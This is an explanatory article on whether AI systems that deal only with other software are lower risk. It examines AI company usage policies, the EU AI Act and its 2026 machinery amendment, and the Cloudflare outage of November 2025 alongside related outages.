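# AI hazards in enterprise and machine-to-machine pipelines with no human end user

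## Why AI that deals with no person is treated as lower risk

Some AI systems send their output to a person, and others send it only to software. A tenant who asks a chatbot whether her landlord can evict her reads the reply and may act on it, perhaps missing a court deadline she cannot get back. A retailer's language model, by contrast, might forecast demand for umbrellas and send orders straight to a wholesaler's software, which accepts each order, sets the stock aside and instructs a warehouse. The first person to see any of this may be an accountant at the end of the month. Much AI regulation, and much of what AI companies require of their customers, treats the chatbot as riskier.

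The tenant is the chatbot's *end user*, the person who receives and uses a system's output directly. She is also a *natural person*, the legal term for an individual human being as opposed to a company. The retailer's model has no end user because it sits in a *machine-to-machine pipeline*, a chain of systems in which each one's output is the next one's input, with no person reading it in between. Many of these systems are ordinary programs, but some are now *AI agents*, language models that run in a loop with tools such as a browser, a database or a payment account. This lets them plan a step, take it, read the result and plan the next one. An agent in a pipeline can place the order or alter the record itself, whereas a plain text generator could only suggest it.

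According to the *proximity view*, an AI system is riskier the more directly it deals with individual people. Good arguments support this view.

### The case for the proximity view

The tenant asked the chatbot because she does not know the law, so she cannot judge whether its answer is right. She also had no say in the terms of service. Some of the harm she risks is irreversible, since compensation two years later does not undo an eviction. The same is true when an illness goes untreated because a chatbot called it harmless.

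A firm that buys the same model is better placed than an individual user in nearly every way. It employs people who know the field and can test the software before connecting it to anything. It can negotiate warranties and buy insurance. If its machines could hurt someone, product-safety and workplace-safety laws already apply, whatever software runs them. Most of what the firm can lose is money, which it can recover from a supplier, from an insurer or through a court. If an automated system orders ten thousand umbrellas instead of one thousand, the retailer can usually return the extra nine thousand.

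A pipeline that handles a million messages a day would also be of little use if a qualified professional had to approve each one. If experts' time is scarce, it makes sense to use it where mistakes are hardest to reverse.

Lawmakers distinguished between people and businesses long before language models existed. The European Union's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms protects natural persons acting outside their trade or profession, but not businesses. The EU's data protection law gives individuals a qualified right to refuse serious decisions that software alone makes about them, and companies have no such right. The EU AI Act also bases its idea of high risk largely on harm to "natural persons".

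### How AI companies draw the line

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has distinguished AI that deals with people from AI that does not more explicitly than its main competitors have, and has revised the distinction several times. Under its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), a business that used the models to give consumers legal, medical or financial advice had to have a qualified professional review the content first and disclose the use of AI. The company banned automated decisions about individuals' credit, jobs and housing.

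Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect in June 2024, moved those decisions from the banned list to a list of seven high-risk areas, alongside insurance, school admissions and automatically published journalism. The policy required human review only for "content or decisions that are provided to consumers or the general public" and for decisions about an individual, but strongly encouraged it for other uses.

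A year later, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), published on August 15, stated most bluntly that the company's high-risk requirements apply when outputs are "consumer-facing, and not for business to business interactions". Anthropic called this a clarification, prompted by the spread of Claude in enterprises. Calling it a clarification seems fair, since the consumer line was already two years old. The new version took effect on September 15. Its disclosure clause, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026), applied to outputs "presented directly to individuals or consumers".

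Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) replaced that version on November 12, 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) described most of the changes as clarifications. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026), a guide for German product teams, reported that the duties for high-risk advice stay the same while the list of areas becomes more exact. Seven broad categories became 11 named areas plus six kinds of physical action, and automated journalism is no longer on the list (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*).

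The high-risk section of Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* no longer applies based on whether an output is consumer-facing. It now exempts "Business operations that do not advise or decide about a specific individual". For example, a firm might use Claude to produce credit assessments of loan applicants and sell them to banks. A reader of the 2025 announcement could have thought the firm exempt, because it sells to businesses and no applicant sees the output. The current text names credit scores used for lending decisions, so a qualified person must review them and the applicant must learn that AI was involved. The umbrella orders remain exempt under either wording.

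The rules on physical actions are new. They apply when hardware acts on the model's output without human approval and could injure someone, whether by driving through a shared space, dispensing a drug or running an industrial process, even if nobody reads the output. For industrial processes, Anthropic counts even "diffuse or indirect harms, such as food poisoning or defective products", so the rules could cover a factory controller several companies removed from the consumer. A qualified individual must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services, and limits on speed, temperature, dose and the like must be built into the equipment or into a controller "independent of model output".

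Those last two requirements are examples of an *automatic stop*, a rule outside the AI system that halts or limits it without a human decision. Other examples are a stock exchange's trading pause and a spending cap on a cloud-computing account. Anthropic requires automatic stops where someone could be physically harmed, but has no matching requirement for an agent that moves a company's money or deletes its data.

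Under this policy, Anthropic's general prohibitions, including those on disrupting critical infrastructure and breaking into computer systems, apply to every customer, including those running business pipelines. Customers are also responsible for whatever their agents do through tools and connected systems. Cornelißen concluded that "the agent did it on its own" is no excuse. Most pipelines are, however, exempt from mandatory expert review and disclosure.

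Neither OpenAI nor Google has written a comparable exemption for business. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids automated decisions that have "a material detrimental impact on individual rights" in fields such as employment, finance and healthcare, unless a human supervises them. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since November 20, forbid automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. This includes any step that materially affects "a person's rights, safety, access to essential services", and the sensitive areas include critical infrastructure and the safety components of products. A model that switched parts of a power grid on and off without human review would probably break OpenAI's rule even if it sent messages only to other machines.

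OpenAI's wording has nevertheless shifted toward effects on individuals. In a November 2025 copy of its *Usage policies*, the ban covered high-stakes "decisions" in sensitive areas and did not mention effects on a person. The newer text widens the ban by adding transactions and submissions. It also adds a clause about effects on a person, but it is hard to tell whether this clause narrows the ban, because OpenAI introduces it with "This includes", which leaves the list open.

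The three companies measure closeness to people in different ways. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic based it on who reads the output, but its current rule for advice and decisions depends on whom the output concerns. OpenAI and Google base it on whose rights or safety the output affects. This last test can cover the most pipeline uses, but it works only if someone can foresee, before connecting the system, that a message between two machines will end up hurting a person.

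### What distance can take away

The proximity view, which treats AI as lower risk when it deals with no person, is hard to fault if we compare one wrong answer with one wrong order. Its critics ask who would notice the mistake. If a chatbot tells a tenant that she owes four hundred years of rent, she will dismiss it or complain. But if a wholesaler's software checks only that an order has a valid product code and a whole number in the quantity field, it will accept an order for ninety thousand umbrellas. Removing the people at the end of a system removes potential victims, but it also removes the people who catch its mistakes.

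This seems to conflict with the claim that the tenant cannot judge legal advice, but both can be true because they concern different errors. She will catch an absurd answer but miss a plausible one that cites a repealed statute. The critics' point is therefore strongest for faults that any person would notice immediately but no program was built to detect.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of 86 academic works, lists difficulty in perceiving harm, the speed at which AI operates and unclear responsibility among the sources of large-scale risk. It does not assess how plausible these sources are, so the list shows little more than that researchers are concerned about them. The review also concludes that such risks tend to build up gradually, which would make slow detection a bigger problem than any single dramatic failure.

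Firms may also be less well protected than the proximity view assumes. *Beyond job displacement*, an opinion piece by the lawyers Liber and Bereczki, argues that companies which build AI into essential work become fragile in ways that EU law does not explicitly address, and that AI vendors often limit or exclude their own liability. Its opening pages give no figures. But if Liber and Bereczki are right about the contracts, even a firm that could in theory bargain may end up signing much the same terms as the tenant did. Who pays when two firms' programs deal with each other is a separate question for the courts.

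The deeper version of the objection comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow sorted systems by how their parts connect. In a loosely coupled system, such as a university, people can delay a step, change the order of the work or find a substitute, and a problem in one department mostly stays there. In a tightly coupled system, such as a chemical plant, processes cannot wait, steps follow a fixed order and there is little slack. For pipelines, *tight coupling* means a link between systems so fast and direct that a fault in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. The umbrella order is tightly coupled to the warehouse if software dispatches it within a second, and loosely coupled if a clerk releases orders every morning.

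Perrow's other factor was complexity, meaning interactions between parts that designers did not plan and operators cannot see as they happen. He argued that serious accidents are "normal" in a system with both factors. They may be rare, but they result from how the system is built, so better operators will not eliminate them. He was also wary of safety devices, because each one adds more parts and interactions. Automatic stops can add to complexity in this way, but that is hardly a reason to do without them.

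Perrow also described parts that do more than one job, such as a heater that warms a tank and also draws off excess heat from a reactor. If the heater breaks down, it causes two problems in different places. This is called *common-mode failure*, in which many systems fail together because they share a part, a model or a source of data. Firms that buy the same language model share a part in this sense.

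This matters for insurance. Suppose 100 firms each run a purchasing agent, and each agent has a 1% chance of a disastrous fault in any year. An insurer covering them all expects one claim a year on average. If the faults are independent, it should see more than five claims in a year only about once every two thousand years, so reserves for five claims are almost always enough. Now suppose all 100 agents run on one model, and the fault lies in the model. Each firm's risk is unchanged and the average is still one claim a year, but all 100 claims arrive together about once a century, which would bankrupt an insurer with reserves for five.

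### Four measures for testing the view

The proximity view rests on four factual assumptions about what happens when a business system fails: experts notice, they can intervene, the damage stays roughly with the parties assigned it by contract, and someone repairs or compensates for it. Each assumption can be tested with a separate measure taken from the record of an incident.

*Detection lag* is the time from when a fault starts to have effects until a person notices that something is wrong. If firms' expertise works as the proximity view assumes, the lag should be short even where nobody reads the output. *Stop time* is the time from the same starting point until the effects are halted. If stop time is much longer than detection lag, people knew about the fault but could not end it, because they lacked access, the cause was obscure, or the system moved too fast. Stop time can also be shorter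 than detection lag, because an automatic stop may halt a fault before anyone notices it.

Spread is the number of systems or firms a fault reaches. The proximity view fits well when a fault stays inside the firm that chose the software or passes only to its direct contract partner. It does not fit well when a fault reaches hundreds of firms through a shared supplier, because most of them had no chance to test the faulty part or bargain over it.

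Public records lean toward incidents that went badly, since a retailer that simply returns a mistaken order seldom publishes a report. The records are therefore a poor guide to how often pipelines fail. They are more useful for judging whether the protections held once a failure had begun, and for that purpose the last measure, who bore the loss, probably matters most. If the firm that deployed the system or its insurer paid, leaving businesses to protect themselves looks reasonable. That view is harder to defend if the loss fell on firms with no contract to rely on, or on people at the far end of the chain who never dealt with any of the systems.

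## The EU AI Act and its 2026 exemption for machinery

The EU AI Act became law in 2024 and is probably the broadest AI law in force. Some parts follow the proximity view closely and others do not follow it at all, so the Act's effect on a pipeline depends on which part covers it.

### How the Act sorts AI systems

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by the purpose intended by the *provider*, the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market. It bans a few purposes, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and classes others as *high-risk*. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep logs, design for human oversight and achieve adequate accuracy and cybersecurity. The Act requires only disclosure for some other systems and sets no specific duties for most. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, cite an assumption that 10% to 20%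 of the EU's AI companies make high-risk systems.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(1), it is high-risk if it is a product or a product's safety component, and an EU law listed in Annex I requires an outside body to assess that product. Under Article 6(2), it is high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Outside critical infrastructure, nearly every entry concerns individuals, for example in deciding who gets a job, benefit or visa.

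An AI system can be high-risk even if the individual never sees its output, as when a program ranks job applicants and sends the ranking to another program. Anthropic's current policy treats such a program similarly. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider also cannot take a system out of the high-risk class just by adding a human reviewer, because the system's purpose stays the same. Several AI systems that together influence a decision about someone count as one system, even if they are agents that "coordinate and interact through linked actions". A provider therefore could not avoid the high-risk class by splitting a hiring program into five agents, none of which decides anything alone.

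Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk to the health, safety or fundamental rights of natural persons. The provider must show that the system does at least one of the following: performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or only does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles individuals never qualifies for this exception. The test refers only to harm to natural persons, even for software that helps to run a water network, so a provider could argue that purely commercial damage does not count.

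The disclosure duty in Article 50 follows the proximity view most closely. Providers must design any system that interacts directly with people so that those people know it is AI, unless this is obvious. The duty does not cover a retailer's model that sends umbrella orders to a wholesaler's software. It also took effect before the high-risk rules. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported that banks won extra time for their high-risk systems but still had to disclose their chatbots from August 2026. A bank must therefore already label a chatbot that gives out branch opening hours, while the provider of an AI safety system for a power grid has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk rules. Convenience is probably part of the reason, since labelling a chatbot takes far less technical preparation than meeting the high-risk rules.

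### Three programs in one bank

Suppose a bank runs three AI programs. One scores individuals who apply for loans, one scores companies, and one trades securities. None of them sends anything to a customer.

Annex III lists the first program's purpose, so the high-risk duties will apply to it. The bank will have to assess the program's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and an applicant who is turned down can demand an explanation of the program's role in the decision. She also has a right under data protection law to refuse automated decisions, which the EU's Court of Justice interpreted broadly in a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so the right could apply to SCHUFA even though it had only supplied a score to the bank and had made no lending decision.

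The second program is not high-risk under the European Commission's draft, which excludes software that judges companies by their balance sheets as long as its provider does not intend it to assess individuals' finances. The draft also excludes assessments of an owner who personally backs her company's loan, on the grounds that the company is the main beneficiary. If the umbrella wholesaler's owner pledged her house for such a loan, the program that assessed her would still not be high-risk.

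Banking law addresses some of this. A bank needs its supervisor's approval before it uses its own models to calculate how much capital it must hold, and DLA Piper (2026) describes the existing rules on banks' models as stringent. But capital rules exist mainly to keep the bank solvent, and they do little to protect a company that loses its credit line because a model processed its accounts incorrectly.

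Trading software does not appear in Annex III either, but here financial law is much more specific. The EU's 2014 directive on financial markets, MiFID II, and the detailed rules that followed in 2017 require firms that trade by algorithm to test their software, limit the price and size of their orders, and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Their monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. Exchanges must be able to pause trading when prices move sharply.

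The trading program is the furthest of the three from any individual, yet it is the only one for which EU law requires automatic stops. A system left out of Annex III can therefore still be regulated. The exclusion looks reasonable where another law covers the danger, as in trading. It looks less reasonable for the umbrella orders, because little beyond ordinary contract law governs them.

### Where closeness to people does not decide

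Critical infrastructure is the clearest exception within Annex III. AI is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, even if it exchanges messages only with pumps and valves. The Act's preamble lists water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centers as examples. Under the 2026 amendment, AI used solely to improve performance, efficiency or convenience does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that balances loads on a grid to save money might therefore still count as a safety component if a fault could cut off power to a hospital.

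Providers of high-risk systems must report *serious incidents*, which include death and serious injury, but also serious harm to property or the environment and "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A fire in an empty factory can therefore qualify. Contrary to the proximity view, providers have up to ten days to report a death but only two to report a serious infrastructure disruption. The word "irreversible" may exclude an outage that ends after six hours, however many firms it stops. The reporting duty has not yet begun. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the starting dates as December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for products.

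European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law regulates AI systems according to their risks, but regulates general-purpose models, the large models on which many applications run, according to their capabilities. The strictest duties fall on models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce any risks found, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, regardless of who the model's customers are.

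The Act defines systemic risk partly by whether harm can spread at scale along the value chain, which resembles the concern about common-mode failure. Testing a model could catch a fault that would otherwise affect 100 purchasing agents at once. Testing is less likely to catch a fault in how those agents connect to their suppliers, because the model's developer may never see those connections.

### How machinery left the Act's direct reach

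The original Act listed machinery in Section A of Annex I, alongside medical devices, toys and lifts. The high-risk rules apply directly to Section A products, on top of the product law. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, so any AI requirements for them have to come through the product law. Industry wanted machinery moved to Section B.

Among governments, Germany, which has a large machine-building industry, pushed hardest for the exemption. Bracy reported in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised German chief executives in April 2026 that he would try to "exempt industrial AI from the current regulatory straightjacket". In July 2025, the head of Siemens, which makes factory automation systems, had already called for changes to the Act and objected to overlapping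 and contradictory rules. That month ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, joined other European companies in asking for a two-year pause.

The trade association DIGITALEUROPE, which organized a joint letter from more than 50 industry associations, published the best-known estimate of the savings. Its *AI omnibus* (2026) claims that exempting machinery saves a typical small or medium-sized firm "up to €600,000" in duplicated compliance costs in the first year. The release attributes the figure to Kilian and colleagues' study but does not show the calculation.

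That study is a weak basis for a figure about machinery. Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organizations in fields from finance to defense, and manufacturing was only one of them. Digital Poland (2025), which appears to summarize the same research, reports that small companies expect to spend up to €200,000 a year on the AI Act alone. Neither number isolates the cost of doing the same check twice. The study is better evidence for a delay, because it found that companies would have about six months between the arrival of technical standards and the deadline but needed at least twelve.

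The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have postponed the high-risk rules without amending the Machinery Regulation. On March 26, 2026, Parliament voted 569 to 45 for lighter AI Act duties on products covered by sector laws (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2026). Negotiations with the Council, which represents the member governments, then overran by a week and ended in a deal early on May 7. Parliament approved the text on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council announced the final adoption on June 29 (Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence*).

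The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on July 24 and took effect three days later, less than a week before the old deadline for high-risk systems. It delayed the Annex III rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the rules for products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. It also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I.

"Exemption" is slightly misleading, because the Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, logs, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The level of protection must be "consistent" with the Act, and the new requirements must apply by August 2, 2028. The rules for cars and aircraft have no such deadline. According to the regulation's preamble, the laws in Section B are expected to take up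 AI requirements "in due course".

The official reason for moving machinery out of the Act was overlap between two laws. The outcome appears to fit the proximity view, since AI in a patient's medical device stayed under the Act while AI in a factory press did not, but that was hardly intended. DIGITALEUROPE wanted medical devices moved too and complained when lawmakers kept them under the Act. People also work next to industrial robots, so machinery is not remote from them.

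### Does machinery law already cover the danger?

Supporters of the exemption argue that machinery law already deals with dangerous machines, so a second check adds cost without adding safety. DIGITALEUROPE called the old arrangement "double conformity assessment", which overstates the problem. Under the AI Act, the manufacturer of a Section A product follows the assessment procedure in the law for that product, and that one assessment includes the AI requirements. The amending regulation's preamble describes the Act as complementing product law "without duplicating" it, but also says that the two laws might overlap for machinery.

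The trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, argue that the exemption leaves workers with a gap until 2028. In their view, the Machinery Regulation contains no AI-specific obligations equivalent to those in the Act. They imagine a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the AI fails to recognize him, and the driver brakes just in time. Afterwards there is no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault.

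The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive in January 2027, contains rules for machine learning. An outside body must assess any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and any machine with such a system built in. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how the system could foreseeably change after sale. Neither the machine nor its operator may alter the safety settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the system is learning. The machine must stay within its defined task and space and be correctable at any time. It must also record data about its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

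If these rules cover the forklift, the missing record in Ståhl and Romani's example should exist. The driver would still have no right to see it under this provision, because the manufacturer has to produce the data only when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The AI Act's requirements do add something, because the Machinery Regulation has nothing like the Act's detailed rules on training data. If the model failed because its training images rarely showed people half hidden by boxes, the AI Act would have required the provider to look for that gap. A machinery inspector might or might not find it through testing.

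It is also unclear whether the forklift is covered, because the Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly fits a model that keeps learning in the warehouse, but many safety models learn only before sale and then stay fixed. Returning machinery to Section A might not solve this, because the AI Act's high-risk class for products depends on whether product law requires an outside assessment. A fixed model that falls outside the Machinery Regulation's rule may therefore fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class too.

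Ståhl and Romani's point about timing is weaker. The AI Act's high-risk duties had never applied to machinery, and the same amendment also postponed them to August 2028 for medical devices, toys and lifts. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will not fall behind those products. The risk is that the Commission finishes late or writes weaker rules, because the Act's own requirements do not come back into force in either case. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use the ones written for the AI Act, although, as Ståhl and Romani point out, a standard can explain how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one.

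Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work, but even the Commission's instructions don't include this duty for machinery. The requirements the Commission must carry over all apply to providers, and the Machinery Regulation governs those who make and sell machines, not the employers who use them. General workplace-safety law still requires the warehouse to train its forklift driver and warn him of the equipment's dangers, but nothing replaces the specific duty to tell him about the AI.

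## The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. A page request goes first to one of Cloudflare's data centers, which are spread across hundreds of cities. Software there filters out attacks, answers from a stored copy if it can, and otherwise forwards the request to the website's own servers. Cloudflare estimates that roughly 20% of websites use its services (Krebs on Security, 2025).

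One of the filters, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a request came from a person or a program. The model gives each request a score from 1 (almost certainly a program) to 99 (almost certainly a person). Cloudflare's customers write rules based on the score, such as blocking every request that scores below 30. Under the proximity view, this model would be low risk, because its output goes to another program and the customers are mostly businesses. On November 18, 2025, a fault in the model's supply of inputs caused Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019.

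### A file that grew too large

The model bases its scores on *features*, which are individual traits of a request. A *feature file* lists the features the model should use. Because operators of malicious bots keep changing their methods, Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes by querying a database, and sent each new version to every machine in its network.

In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), traced the failure to a change that engineers made to database permissions at 11:05 UTC to improve security and reliability. Before the change, a user who listed a table's columns saw only the entries in the main database. Afterwards, the user also saw entries for the underlying tables that hold the data. The query that built the feature file asked for every column of a named table without specifying the database, so it began to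 return duplicates.

The software that read the file had memory set aside for up to 200 features, and only about 60 were in use. Prince wrote that the file doubled in size, which would give about 120 features, but also that the bad file had more than 200, which would mean it more than tripled. The file exceeded the limit, so the code that checked the limit returned an error. The surrounding code had no instructions for handling that error and crashed. The *proxy*, the program that handles visitors' requests, then sent visitors an error page instead of the website.

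At first the network failed intermittently, because engineers were rolling out the permission change gradually across the database's machines. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on a machine that already had the change. Every five minutes Cloudflare sent out a new file, and its whole network recovered or failed depending on whether that file was good or bad. Eventually every database machine had the change, so all the files were bad.

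### Minutes to notice, three hours to stop

The opening of Prince's post puts the first significant failures at 11:20, but its timeline puts the first errors in customers' traffic at 11:28. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by ThousandEyes, a Cisco service that monitors the internet independently, reports errors from about 11:30. An automated test at Cloudflare detected the problem at 11:31, and staff began investigating at 11:32. The detection lag, which runs until a person notices, was therefore four or twelve minutes, depending on which starting time is used.

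Stopping the fault took much longer. Cloudflare halted the creation of new feature files at 14:24 and had a good file in place worldwide by 14:30, when most traffic recovered. Stopping the main failure therefore took just over three hours, counting from either start time. The last services recovered at 17:06. A month later, *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's plan for preventing similar outages, put the length at about two hours and ten minutes. That figure fits neither start time, though it may exclude periods when the network was working.

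The alternation between good and bad files was one reason for the delay. Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (2025) points out that a fault that comes and goes is generally much harder to diagnose than a stable one. Internal faults do not usually fix themselves and come back, so staff suspected that someone was flooding the network with traffic, as attackers had done recently. Cloudflare's public status page, which ran on another company's systems, then went down too. This was a coincidence, but it made some staff think an attacker was targeting both.

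Staff also began by investigating the wrong system, because the first symptom appeared in a storage service that depended on the proxy. They tried to fix that service until 13:05, when they routed it around the failing software. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the cause, but new files kept going out for another 47 minutes. Cloudflare later acknowledged that its security controls had kept staff from tools they needed, and that the outage had also taken down some internal systems meant to help repair the network.

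Entropic Thoughts' *Questions for Cloudflare*, a critique by a software blogger, argues that Cloudflare had the means to fix the problem from the start, by copying an older file into place, but that its operators did not know which part was failing. This seems right about the first two hours, though lack of access probably explains some of the last hour.

Cloudflare's customers could see that their websites were down, but they could not test or repair the feature file. Their main option was to send visitors directly to their own servers. ThousandEyes saw the first customers do this at about 11:48, when Cloudflare publicly acknowledged the problem. The social network X switched at around 13:40 and became reachable again, although the network delay from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds. Krebs on Security reported that many others could not switch, because they needed Cloudflare's customer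 portal to do it or because Cloudflare also ran the directory that points visitors to their site. Customers who did switch lost Cloudflare's protection against attacks while they bypassed it. Prince apologized but did not mention compensation, so customers probably bore much of the loss.

### The proxy that kept running

When the outage occurred, Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its proxy to a new one. The new version returned errors, while the old one kept forwarding requests but could not compute bot scores properly, so it gave all traffic a score of zero.

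Cloudflare's documentation defines a bot score of zero as "Not computed", outside the normal range of 1 to 99. A rule that blocks every score below 30 also blocks zero, so it would have blocked real people. Prince confirmed that customers with rules to block bots would have seen many such false positives.

The effect depended on how a customer had written the rule. Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots*, a guide for customers, currently suggests several versions. One blocks any visitor scoring below 30, except known good bots such as Google's. Another blocks visitors who score exactly 1 and gives an extra test to those who score above 1 and below 30. A score of zero meets neither condition, so this second version would let every bot through. The same fault could have turned paying customers away from one shop and removed another shop's protection against bots, without an error message at either.

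The old proxy did less damage overall. Customers who did not use bot scores in their rules noticed nothing, and Cloudflare's engineers moved two of its own services back to the old proxy at 13:05 to reduce the harm. Its quiet failure is nevertheless more instructive for machine-to-machine pipelines because it was much harder to detect. Error pages are easy to count, and both Cloudflare's automated test and an outside company picked them up within minutes. But a bot score of zero is a valid value, just as the order for ninety thousand umbrellas is valid to the wholesaler's software because its format is correct. A shop that was turning away its customers would have had a log full of blocked bots, which is also what the log looks like when the filter works correctly.

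If every customer had still been on the old proxy, there would have been far fewer errors to alert anyone at 11:31, and Cloudflare might have learned of the fault only when enough customers complained.

The 200-feature limit also caught the bad file partly by luck, because the limit was meant to save memory. A file that had only doubled, to 120 features, would have passed. The duplicates might then have distorted the scores, depending on how the model uses the list. Entropic Thoughts raises the broader question of whether Bot Management could recognize a feature file that loads normally but contains nothing useful about bots.

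### Was this an AI hazard?

The immediate causes of the outage were a careless database query and an unhandled error, either of which could occur in software that contains no AI. The model could not produce a score on the new proxy, and the zero on the old proxy was a placeholder, so neither failure was a wrong prediction.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had a longer outage on October 20, 2025 that involved only ordinary automation, unlike its December 2025 incident with an AI coding agent. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, it began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, in the automated system that maintains internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. One program writes plans for the address records, and three independent copies of a second program carry them out. One copy, which was running unusually slowly,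 checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it acted, another copy had installed a much newer plan. The slow copy replaced that plan with its old one. The faster copy then ran a routine clean-up and deleted the old plan as out of date. This left the address record for the Northern Virginia region empty, and the automation could not repair it. Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but backlogs caused further failures until 2:20 that afternoon. In one, automatic health checks took working equipment out of service until engineers switched off part of the automation. AWS disabled the address automation worldwide until it could fix the fault.

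The outage was connected to AI through its trigger, which Cloudflare describes as an automatic update to its Bot Management classifier. The classifier needs fresh inputs to keep up with attackers, so Cloudflare sent the update file to every machine every few minutes. It trusted the file because its own systems had produced it. The first remedy Cloudflare promised was to check such files as strictly as if an outside user had submitted them.

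The outage counts as an AI hazard only if the term covers the systems that feed a model and act on its output, as well as the model's own behavior. This broader meaning seems more useful for deciding which systems need oversight, because even a very thorough evaluation of the model would have missed the fault.

### Releasing changes in stages

Cloudflare already released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans. An automatic stop could undo the release if measurements such as the error rate got worse. Cloudflare had not applied these safeguards to *configuration*, the settings and data files that change how installed software behaves. A configuration change reached 90% of its servers within seconds, a clear case of tight coupling.

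Besides stricter checks on Cloudflare's own files, Prince promised more *kill switches* for turning off faulty features across the network, limits on the computing power that error reports could use, and a review of how each part of the proxy fails. Less than three weeks later, on December 5, a kill switch helped cause another outage. Engineers were protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, and were releasing the main change in stages. An internal testing tool could not handle that change, so they used a kill switch to turn the tool off through the configuration system that updates every server within seconds. They had never used the kill switch on that type of rule before, and doing so exposed a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. Websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for 25 minutes, according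 to Cloudflare (2025). This time only the old proxy failed. Cloudflare believed that the changes it had planned after November would have helped, but it had not finished them.

In the *Code Orange* plan, published two weeks later, Cloudflare gave this work priority over everything else, but the work then contributed to a third outage. Engineers wanted to automate a risky manual task, removing blocks of internet addresses at customers' request. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explained in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the new program requested the blocks awaiting deletion but left a value blank, so the system that received the request returned every block. The program had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total, when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. Most customers were unaffected because the program was working through the blocks gradually. Hochstein (2026) observed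 in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* that a system meant to improve reliability had contributed to the incident, which is close to Perrow's worry about safety devices.

By May 2026, Cloudflare had finished the program. A new system called Snapstone releases configuration in stages, monitors the effects and reverses bad changes automatically. Software that receives an unreadable file should now keep using the previous one ("fail stale"). If it has no previous file, it either blocks traffic or lets traffic through without the feature, depending on which is safer for that product. Bot Management would let traffic through. Cloudflare also uses AI to review all its code against a set of rules, including one that prohibits the type of instruction that crashed the proxy in November. It expects the same bad file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught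 it.

Staged release catches a fault only if the fault appears while checks are running. Microsoft runs a similar network, Azure Front Door, and was already releasing configuration in stages when it had a global outage on October 29, 2025. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, reported that a faulty configuration passed every health check because the crash came later, during a clean-up step. By then the configuration had reached the whole network and replaced the "last known good" copy that Microsoft kept for emergencies. Microsoft has since made its servers finish processing a new configuration before the check, and lengthened a typical rollout from 5–10 minutes to about 45.

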